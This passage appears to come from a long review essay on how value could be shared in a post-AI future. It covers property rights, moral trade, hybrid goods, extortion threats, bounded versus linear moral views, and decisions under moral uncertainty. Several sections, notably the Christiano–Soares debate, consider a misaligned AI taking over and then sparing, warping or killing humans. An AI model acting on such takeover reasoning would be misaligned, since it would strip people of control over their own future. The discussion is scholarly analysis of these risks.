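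People with such values could get their share by keeping property they already own, by receiving a grant from successors who care about them a little, or by trading for it.

### Keeping property and rights

Hanson's argument for relying on law was about whether robots would respect human property. If they do, it also matters which humans own what. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a forum post, criticises a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before human-level AI determines permanent property rights over the cosmos. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass remains, though its members are rich by 2026 standards. The critic sees at least a 95% chance that the real future will be worse than this scenario and would be grateful to get the scenario, but refuses to accept permanent inequality as the default.

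Even a poor owner in such a world might have enormous resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an equal division would give each of the 8 billion people now alive two and a half galaxies. Someone who wants a good life for their family and descendants could hardly use one. But someone with linear values, for whom twice the resources are worth twice as much, cares a great deal about who owns the rest. Dividing the galaxies in proportion to present wealth would give most weight to the values of people who are rich now.

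*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful about ordinary institutions. It argues that in the far future markets could still allocate goods efficiently, and democracies could still supply public goods, correct their errors and make room for reasonable disagreement. It also says democracies would be able to commit to peaceful redistribution, which would answer part of the complaint about an underclass. But the power to redistribute could also threaten a minority's small share, because a majority that dislikes the minority's plans could use it to take their galaxies.

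### A grant from successors who care slightly

If an AI took over and ignored human property, people might still survive because the AI cared about them a little. Christiano and Soares debated this in 2023, in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Like Yudkowsky, Soares argued that the wish for a varied universe is itself a human value. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

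Christiano used "kindness" to mean roughly the fraction of an agent's resources that it would spend on helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources this way. People do kill cows, but for a meaningful benefit, and they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small one.

An AI would need very little kindness to spare us. On Ord's 2021 figures, leaving the Earth all its sunlight would take about half a billionth of the Sun's output. Waiting for our sake would also mean losing about three galaxies a year, as they move out of reach. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of the reachable galaxies could wait about two days, while one willing to give up a billionth could wait more than six years. This fits Christiano's view that at a trillionth, people might survive only as stored records of their brains, to be run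 later, but at a billionth, no one would have to die.

Humans are the only minds of this kind observed so far, and at least a millionth of their preferences are kind. Christiano therefore found it striking that Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90% confident that AIs would have a million times less kindness. He argued that if an AI has a messy collection of preferences, as people do, there are many chances for a trillionth of them to be kind, and training puts hardly any pressure on amounts that small. He added that developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind. But he found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still fairly dumb, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and long enough training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would remove it.

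Soares conceded that an AI which spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way would have a decent chance of giving them an enjoyable future. But he thought there were far too many wrong ways to do it. For example, an AI might grant wishes, and only the most careful people could use theirs without ruining themselves. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply fulfil its desires. Similarly, an AI with a little to spare for humans might prefer to spend it on something close to humans that it liked better.

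Christiano replied that most people who tried to help a weaker species and found that it hated the help would try something else. Respecting someone's autonomy doesn't require a theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant added that a helper who was unsure could leave the species alone. This is a good answer to the worry about clumsy benevolence, and Soares changed his view slightly. He thought the argument plausibly supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a random unfriendly AI would warp existing people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them.

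Being kept alive but warped may be worse than dying. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth of cruelty, or enjoy exercising power over others. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted, and said he was arguing only against the claim that it wouldn't care at all. The human example has a similar weakness, since humans protect rare animals but also run factory farms. Another commenter, who would spend a large fraction of their own money to end factory farming, said they wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. An AI could likewise treat everyone now alive well but see no reason for there to be any more humans.

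A third objection was that an AI that reflected deeply would lose this sort of kindness, because it would prefer to help idealised beings rather than the flawed ones that happened to exist. Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to people, and he didn't believe that humans would give up 99% of their kindness if they had time to think.

Even if an AI granted humanity a small share of resources, it might keep most of the universe for its own purposes. Soares described the best case as a small, limited and ultimately childless future for humanity. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought handing control to AI would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. His argument that an AI might make such a grant should comfort someone who mainly hopes to survive, but it offers much less to someone with linear values, who would need an AI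 with broader sympathies. Soares considers that possibility in *Niceness is unnatural*. If developers found it fairly easy to instil the kind of caring that people have, he writes, an AI might not share our taste in art or humour but might still cooperate with us and let us use a sizeable portion of the stars.

### Moral trade

People who have something to offer can trade instead of relying on kindness. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering and gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. She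 roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, he directs several hundred dollars a year to poverty with little inconvenience to himself, and both think the world is better for it.

Trade can work even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would cancel out, they give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both support. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each would then see the two opposing donations as equivalent to $500 for their own campaign, and should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

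In the model, moral trade raises q. Victoria owns no more than before, but she has changed how Paul uses what he owns. A small share of resources can therefore achieve much more than it could alone when the people who control the rest don't much mind doing what its owners want.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Receipts, regular checks or money held as a deposit can help with the first. Contracts can't do much about the second, because even Paul may not know what he would otherwise have done. There are few working markets for moral trade. In the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, websites matched voters in safe and swing states who were willing to exchange votes. A site that would have cancelled out Democratic and Republican donations and sent the money to charity closed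 before it made any trades, presumably for legal reasons. Ord doubts that the gains from moral trade could ever match those from ordinary trade, though he thinks they could be large.

### Dividing the galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the whole reachable universe in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will converge on the correct moral view and act on it, so they ask what a minority who did so could achieve. That minority might be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

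In their main example, most people hold common-sense values and would consider a common-sense utopia nearly ideal, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies. The utilitarians lose one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority had little use for the others, so each group gets a future close to the best it could have had. MacAskill gives a similar example in a short summary of the essay, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies.

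Both deals work because the parties value different things. Groups might also differ in how soon they want resources, how much risk they will accept, or whether they prefer habitable planets to beautiful nebulae. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such bargains easier, because it could write contracts that neither side can break and search for deals with almost no effort. That would help with Ord's first problem of trust, but even a perfect contract couldn't establish what somebody would have done without it.

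### Goods that serve two moral views

If both groups want as many galaxies as possible and don't care where they are, neither can gain by swapping galaxies. They can still gain if some use of resources serves both views at once, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom. They could fill both territories with people who are blissful and wise, instead of building one blissful society and one wise one.

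Suppose two groups have one galaxy each. If each group makes its galaxy ideal by its own standards, it gets 1 unit of value. If they instead make both galaxies hybrids that each group considers 80% as good as its ideal, each gets 1.6 units. They would gain nothing if the hybrids were only 50% as good, and even perfect hybrids would only double what each group had. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly optimal for a hundred different value systems, which probably doesn't exist.

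A small minority could in principle more than double what it gets. Suppose it owns one galaxy out of 100, and a hybrid is 99.5% as good as the majority's ideal and 50% as good as the minority's. If every galaxy becomes a hybrid, the majority's total rises from 99 to 99.5 and the minority's from 1 to 50. But if neither group sees any value in the other's ideal, a hybrid can benefit both only when its two scores total more than 100%. This is hard to achieve when both groups hold linear views and each wants something very specific. A compromise between two precise ideas of the best possible experience might score a few percent on each, and both groups would do better alone.

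People whose values look alike may even have less to gain from trading with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which god deserves it. No single act of worship can satisfy them both, so each may gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

If linear views gain little from trade, most of what they achieve depends on how much they own beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with approximately linear preferences. With one altruist per thousand people, that is 1%. They expect altruists to be overrepresented in this group because few people today care about anything on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually altruistic. But reflection might make many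 more people's values linear, and very rich people who have everything else might start to want galaxies as collector's items or ever more shrines to themselves. So far, wealth doesn't seem to have made people much more generous. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

On this guess, one person in twenty would have to be an altruist for altruists to make up half of the people with linear values, and the altruists would still have to agree on what is best. No data support the factor of ten, so its main use is to illustrate how a linear view could start with a larger share than its popularity suggests and still achieve far less than half the possible value.

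People with linear values could gain much more by all funding something they each value slightly. Forethought gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. If they act separately, they all simulate themselves, and each gets 1 unit of value. If they all build civilisations instead, each gets a thousandth of a unit from every one of the million galaxies, or 1,000 units in total.

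With fewer than a thousand owners, the switch would leave everyone worse off, so this kind of bargain only works if power is widely spread. It also requires enforcement, because each owner would do best if everybody else switched and they didn't. The essay favours taxes to fund shared goods that people vote for, and finds that voluntary contracts don't easily solve the problem, even with superintelligent help. All of this depends on people still sharing some goal after they have thought about what they want, and on that goal being worth pursuing.

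### Power, bans and timing

The gains from trade disappear if a few people control everything. A small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. MacAskill argues in *How to make the future better* that a dictator probably won't hold that view and would then have nobody else to trade with. One reader objected that this ignores acausal trade, in which parties who never interact cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. They were more worried that a competitive, decentralised world would derail the philosophical progress needed to find such opportunities.

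Dividing power isn't enough if a majority can ban what a minority values most. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as arguably not very harmful to society and highly valued by a minority. If the best possible experiences seem strange or distasteful to most people, voters might ban those too. The minority then couldn't create the future it wants, however many resources it owned.

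The result also depends on when people bargain. Someone who is poor by future standards might give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life. Once they are rich enough to have that life anyway, only more galaxies will interest them, and they will be much harder to satisfy. People also don't yet know what they would value on reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a fair procedure now than after they learn whom it favours.

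Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a bargain between the United States and China before either has a decisive advantage in AI. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and otherwise gets 1. If each values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth only 100 guaranteed units to either side, and both would greatly prefer an agreement that gives them 5,000 each. An equal split remains attractive to both only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%, so they would need to agree before the winner is obvious.

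Two powers with linear values would gain nothing by sharing, because the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than the 5,000 from sharing. An agreement to share would also be hard to enforce, because no higher authority could stop a country that became strong enough to take everything. The two sides might grow in step and retaliate against small violations, but this works only if neither can gain a decisive lead in one move. An early agreement may also commit people to terms they would reject after more thought.

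### Threats

Bargaining can also reward people for making the world worse. In an ordinary trade, both sides end up better off than if they hadn't traded. But if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he agrees or refuses, Bob is likely to think the world would have been better if Alice had never been involved.

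Ord discusses a milder version of this problem, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. He thinks such incentives could reduce the benefits of moral trade but are unlikely to make it harmful, because people would stop making offers that did more harm than good. This is less reassuring when the other side starts with a threat, because Bob can refuse to pay but can't be sure that Alice won't carry it out anyway.

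On views that weigh bads heavily, even a few executed threats could cancel the benefits of trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If the other 99% were used ideally, and goods and bads counted equally, the future would still be worth 98% of the best possible. If bads counted a hundred times as much, the total would be 99 − 100, or −1%, and an empty universe would be better. Threats that nobody carries out can also do damage, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people.

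Laws against extortion and blackmail already exist, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that no legal system yet draws the line in a way that rules out every threat of this kind. Such threats are the largest danger in their account and among the least studied. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into the subject deeply, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make them more likely.

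### The verdict for each type of moral view

MacAskill and Moorhouse's verdict on a view depends on whether the view puts a ceiling on value, how heavily it weighs bads, and whether it combines goods and bads into a single total. On views that keep separate totals, a large civilisation might reach the ceiling for goods and still be unable to compensate for the bads. The middle column of the table covers the case where people use a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carry out threats.

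| Moral view | Would trade lead to a mostly-great future? | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, single total, bads not weighed heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, single total, bads weighed heavily | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Bounded above, separate totals | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at best and probably below zero if bads have no limit or a much larger one | More hopeful |
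| Unbounded, bads not weighed heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others | Still unlikely |
| Unbounded, bads weighed heavily | Unlikely | Still unlikely |

So a small share plus trade is probably enough according to three of the five types of view if nobody carries out threats, but only one if some people do. It isn't enough according to linear views in either case, because people who hold them start with too little and can't buy much more.

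MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure which view is correct, so they recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. They also recommend setting aside a small fraction of all resources for the views that are easiest to satisfy. If that took 1% of the galaxies, people with a linear view would lose at most 1% of what they could have had, while people with more modest values could get nearly everything they wanted.

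## How much value a small share or a flawed future can hold

Moral views differ on how value grows with resources. This is why some have more to gain from trade than others, and it largely determines how good a small or flawed future can be.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best feasible one by its standards, and *fussy* if only a narrow range do. To test a view, they consider the ways the future might go if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of those futures, weighted by likelihood, would be mostly great by its standards. They conclude that nearly all plausible views are fussy. They admit this isn't obvious, because it implies that many futures most people would consider wonderful are worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60%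 chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction.

### Linear views

On a linear view, each large parcel of resources adds to the total independently of the others. Some use of a parcel must then be the most valuable, and the best future repeats that use everywhere. It might be a planet whose civilisation lasts for an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A future's value, as a share of the best possible, is the fraction of resources that people use multiplied by how good their uses are, on average, compared with the best use. A civilisation that used 90% of the reachable galaxies half as well as possible would achieve 45% of the best possible value, narrowly failing to be mostly great.

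Moorhouse and MacAskill think "half as well as possible" is already a demanding standard, because they expect a few uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others, just as a few people are far richer than everyone else. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky, who said the moments of bliss during his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. They also cite a preliminary survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

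This evidence is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that either writer would have made the trade, and we can learn little about the best use of a galaxy from people's memories of intense experiences. Their better argument is that a very advanced civilisation could arrange matter in so many ways that the best arrangement would probably be far better than whatever people chose for other reasons. If it were a hundred times better, a civilisation could use every galaxy and still achieve only 1% of the possible value.

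They add that uncertainty about this has much the same effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use is a million times as good as a typical one, and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good. On average, the best use is then about 100,000 times as good. But there is still a 90% chance that typical uses are half as good as the best, so a civilisation that used everything would probably be mostly great. Uncertainty makes finding the best use more important, but it doesn't make it likely that people will fall far short.

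The usual objection to linear views is that they are fanatical. If common-sense utopia is worth one part in 10²² of the best feasible future, then a one-in-100,000 chance of that future, with extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because those would be even more fanatical.

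A utilitarian might also gain less from extra galaxies than the linear formula implies. Someone who hoped to produce infinite value, or to trade acausally with distant civilisations, would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a person would still be fussy, because the future would have to pursue a very unusual goal to satisfy them.

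### A ceiling on the value of the universe

The obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it most natural to apply the ceiling to the universe as a whole, but a ceiling applied that way makes almost no practical difference.

Take v(x) = x/(1 + x) again, where x is now all the good in the universe. If the universe is otherwise empty, a thousand units of good from humanity are worth only about twice as much as one. But if aliens elsewhere have already produced a million units, humanity's thousand units raise v 999 times as much as a single unit would. The curve is then almost straight over the range we can affect, so someone with this view should act as if value were linear.

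The argument depends on there being a great deal of value elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this very likely, because on leading theories the part of the universe we can observe is a tiny fraction of the whole, which may be infinite. But if the universe already contained an infinite amount of good, this function would be at its upper limit, and nothing humanity did could raise it.

### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

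A ceiling on value has more effect if it applies only to what humanity adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. Someone who judges value this way cares about what happens inside the bubble, however many others there are. The ceiling also has to be low enough for us to get near it with the resources we can reach, or value will again be roughly linear in resources.

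A judge who cares about the difference we make can prefer a worse universe. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens have produced nothing and an even chance that they have produced 10 units of good. Plan A adds 10 units in the first case and 5 in the second, for a total of 10 or 15. Plan B adds 16 or 1, for a total of 16 or 11. Plan B is better for the universe, because an even chance of 11 or 16 beats an even chance of 10 or 15. But a judge who applies x/(1 + x) to humanity's contribution alone gives A an average score of 0.87 and B only 0.72. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it a major problem for every view of this kind.

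### Whether to net out the bads

A view that sets a low ceiling on humanity's contribution may still be hard to satisfy because of how it treats harm. One method scores goods and bads separately, then subtracts the score for bads from the score for goods. The other subtracts bads from goods first, then scores the result. We can compare the two methods by giving bads the same curve as goods, so that v(−x) = −v(x).

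| Future | Goods | Bads | Separate scores | Netted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, with a flaw | 10 | 1 | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | v(9) = 0.90 |
| Smaller, without one | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The methods rank these futures in opposite orders. The larger future stays ahead until it contains 5 units of bads if the judge subtracts bads from goods before scoring, but only until about 0.08 units if the judge scores goods and bads separately. With separate scoring, the value of the goods is already close to its ceiling, so more goods add little, while the first few bads fall on the steepest part of their curve.

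If common-sense utopia is mostly great, then one solar system's worth of good achieves at least half of the greatest possible value, and one solar system's worth of bad does at least half of the greatest possible damage. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then score less than 0.5 if it devoted the resources of just one star to bad ends. An equal share of the world's wealth today, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

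The simple model applies x/(1 + x) to the total V, so it subtracts harms from goods before applying the function. A judge who scores harm separately cares about even a very small amount of it, however large the share.

Both methods have implications that are hard to accept. Suppose a judge scores goods and bads separately, and the score for bads can't fall below −1. A world with 1,000 units of bads and no goods scores −0.999, so further suffering could lower its score by at most 0.001. Adding 0.002 units of good raises the score by about 0.002, so the judge would accept unlimited extra suffering in exchange for that tiny good. Removing the lower limit avoids this, but then enough bads outweigh any amount of goods, and the view becomes even fussier.

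If the judge nets goods against bads first, a tiny change can make an enormous difference. A future with a million galaxies of misery and enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them exactly is equal in value to extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes it mostly great. A floor on harm also causes problems here. In a world with a net total of −1,000, the judge would welcome an even chance of either cancelling all the bads or multiplying them without limit, because the gamble scores about −0.5, which is higher than the world's current score. Without a floor, extinction may be preferable to taking even a small risk. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, extinction is better than a chance of the worst greater than about one in 10,000, even if the best future is the only other possibility.

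Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore find that a view is easygoing only if it sets a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution and nets goods against bads before applying that ceiling. They consider such a view implausible because it has all of these difficulties. But linear views have a serious difficulty of their own, which is fanaticism. Someone who finds fanaticism harder to accept than the million-galaxies example could reasonably remain easygoing.

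*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) is a forum summary of the essay. One reader suggested avoiding that example by multiplying a population's average wellbeing by a function of its size that levels off. One more happy solar system would then hardly change either number, so it couldn't turn a worthless future into a great one. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, and agreed that it solves this problem. He added that the judge would still have to count only the difference humanity makes, and would probably still find considerable reason to favour extinction. The reader, who leans towards linear values anyway, accepted both points.

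### A ceiling for each kind of experience

MacAskill has since developed another bounded view with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) starts from a problem that receives little attention. It compares a vast population of people who lead very good and very different lives with a population of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. Most people prefer the varied world, but nearly every formal theory ranks the copies higher. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its happiest member seems to be an improvement, since nobody loses. The result has the same levels of wellbeing as the world of copies, so a theory based only on those levels must rate the two equally. It follows that, on such a theory, the copies are better than the original varied world.

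The saturation view gives each kind of experience its own place in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. An experience adds value at its place and just around it, but each near-duplicate adds less than the one before. The value of a world is the sum of these contributions across the landscape, minus a corresponding sum for bad experiences.

Suppose there are just two kinds of experience, different enough that neither affects the other's score, and x units of either kind score x/(1 + x). Ten units of one kind score 0.91, while five units of each score 1.67 in total. If the same resources produce a fifth less of the second kind, splitting them equally still scores 1.63. The total has a ceiling, so the view avoids fanaticism, and on small scales it behaves much like a linear view.

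This makes some futures with unfamiliar values look better. A galaxy of beings who enjoyed things no human had ever felt could add more value than another galaxy of people like us, as long as their experiences were good. A civilisation that found the best experience and copied it everywhere would waste most of its opportunity. The view also counts bads separately from goods, but each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape, so one solar system's suffering needn't account for half of the possible harm.

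Readers of the shorter newsletter version of Forethought's *The Saturation View* raised serious objections. One pointed out that giving one person a sweet unlike any tasted before could count for more than giving any number of people blissful lives of a familiar kind. If suffering works the same way, condemning people to a familiar kind of torment could count for almost nothing. The same reader argued that in an infinite universe every kind of experience would already be so common that nothing we did would matter. Another asked why value should have a ceiling when it could keep growing ever more slowly. Without the ceiling, a large enough number of barely worthwhile lives could again outweigh any utopia.

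In a follow-up post to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill replies to the objection that variety can make a world better without making anyone in it better off. He says anyone who prefers the varied world already accepts that the pattern of lives matters, and that people who value art or nature for its own sake accept something similar. He also compares this preference to choosing a life of many wonderful experiences over one in which the best moment repeats forever. This is a fair defence of caring about variety, but it doesn't explain why torment should matter less when similar torment already exists, since it is just as bad for the victim. MacAskill concedes that some of the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept.

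### Value as a product of factors

Setting aside the form of a moral view, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an abundant future could go wrong on many separate questions. If people in common-sense utopia own digital minds as they own software today, those minds might live far worse lives than they could. If digital minds get the vote instead, they could multiply until they outvoted everyone else, and someone who thinks human values are especially important might consider nearly everything lost. A small population of excellent lives wastes most of what was possible if all wellbeing counts equally. But a vast population of happy, very short-lived minds might be worse than nothing if only wellbeing above some threshold counts in a life's favour.

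Even impatience could be ruinous. Suppose future people care 2% less about each successive year. They would accept one unit of value now in exchange for losing a quarter of a unit every year for a million years, starting 150 years from now. They would count the total loss as about 0.6 units, while someone who cares equally about every year would count it as about 250,000.

The inhabitants might not notice such mistakes, especially if they had engineered themselves to be satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think we underestimate how far away a near-best future is. People often imagine that one more achievement would make their lives almost perfect, then raise their expectations once they reach it.

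They represent this by treating the value of the future as the product of several scores, each between 0 and 1 and each answering one question. One very low score then ruins the result, and many slightly imperfect scores can do nearly as much damage. Neither would happen if they averaged the scores instead.

| Scores | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Twenty factors at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
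| 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Five independent random factors, mean result | 0.03 | 0.50 |

In the last row, each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and the one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64. Only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great, meaning they score at least half that, and this is below the 1% threshold for fussiness. If value is the average of the five factors rather than their product, about 62% of futures are mostly great.

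The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether value is a product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chronic pain or depression can leave a person far from the best possible life even when everything else is going well. This supports the view that the factors interact to some extent, but not that they fully multiply, since few people would say that a life with loving relationships, interesting work and chronic pain is worth almost nothing.

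The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a civilisation that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population ethics too. If all five factors always had the same score, the mean result would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, even though no factor's average would change. Moorhouse made the general point in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary.

Another criticism is that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because a product of positive numbers can't be negative. Allowing negative factors would not easily fix this, because two of them multiply to a positive, so a future with two terrible flaws would count as good. The model would need a separate term for harm. When a reader asked in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* why the series assumed a positive future, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures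 to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider them unimportant or very unlikely.

The omission could change whether a flawed future counts as good overall. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of comparable goods. At a weight of ten, a civilisation that used 90% of its resources perfectly and 10% for equally intense bads would score 0.9 − 1.0, or −0.1.

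MacAskill argues that we can gain more by improving the future than by making sure we have one. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best feasible value, removing all risk of extinction adds 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future ideal adds 72. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the forum summary, objected to the practical lesson people might draw from this. If value depends on a great many factors, he argued, fixing one still leaves many others wrong, so the future might rise only from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth. He thought we could gain more by preventing disasters, such as a whimsical dictatorship, in worlds where people would otherwise get most things right.

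MacAskill answered that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that people can also work on things that improve many factors at once. He accepted Shulman's argument in cases where the future would go well because its inhabitants work out what is good and pursue it, but rejected it where the future would go well only because an easygoing moral view happens to be correct. In the second case, we have to compare how much is at stake on different moral views, and assigning the best future a value of 1 on each view doesn't settle that.

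### Choosing under moral uncertainty

Most people are unsure which of these views is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who splits their confidence equally among three utilitarian views and can choose between a cautious option and an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

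| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Cautious option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

The simplest method is to average the columns. Common-sense utopia then scores about 0.53, so it is as good as a 53% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise (Moorhouse and MacAskill say 54%). The cautious option also scores 0.53. The ambitious option scores about −333, almost entirely because of the last column.

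But this average assumes that the step from extinction to the best future matters equally on all three views, which seems natural only because of the choice of scale. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, that discovery made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If the best future must always score 1, a benefit of fixed size, such as one more happy planet, would then count for less than a billionth as much in the average as it did before. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that learning the universe is bigger should remove nearly all the influence of the view on which size matters most.

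They prefer methods that don't depend on the extremes in this way. One is to look for cases where two views plainly agree. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. That means multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so their columns can stay as they are. The cautious option now averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Replacing 10,000 with any other large number would still give the ambitious option a nearly tenfold advantage.

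The result is strong enough to cast some doubt on the method. The ambitious option would still score about twice as high as the cautious one even if its 30% chance of failure were entirely a chance of the worst future.

Another method scales each view so that its values vary by the same amount over a fixed range of possible outcomes, and no view has higher stakes in general. With this method, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options almost equally attractive, with the cautious one slightly ahead. One objection to giving unbounded views much weight at all is that, on those views, the stakes are highest in possible worlds where far more value is within reach than in ours, so they should have little influence over what we do here.

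Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which option to choose, but they think both of their preferred methods make unbounded views count for more than a simple average would when every option is better than extinction. Someone fairly confident in an easygoing view may therefore still have to act rather fussily. But the same three views, held with the same confidence, can favour either option depending on how we compare the views, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to do that.

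### Small fractions of an enormous best

A future can score low on this scale and still be good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that a future worth 0.00001 of the best sounds barren and hollow, though it might be wildly better than anything people have known. The joy and freedom of people in common-sense utopia would be just as real even though other galaxies could have held more value.

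The fraction still matters to the choices of someone with linear values, because it measures how much they would think worth risking for something better. That doesn't mean they should aim only at the very best. Another reader in the thread, who also has roughly linear values, compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. The reader argued that we would probably miss the one ideal island, so we should improve the ship so that it reliably finds better waters. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale allows for this, because a rise from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is exactly as good on it as a rise from 45% to 55%.

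## How close the values of AI systems are to human values

On any of these moral views, the value of an AI-run future depends largely on what the AIs want. Barnett expects them to want recognisable things, while Soares expects a misaligned AI to want something worthless. Nobody can examine such AIs yet, but researchers can ask existing language models what they prefer, watch how they behave, and track how their answers and behaviour change during training. This research tests some of the assumptions behind the hopeful and pessimistic views, but it does not yield a figure for the overlap q.

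### Preferences in forced choices

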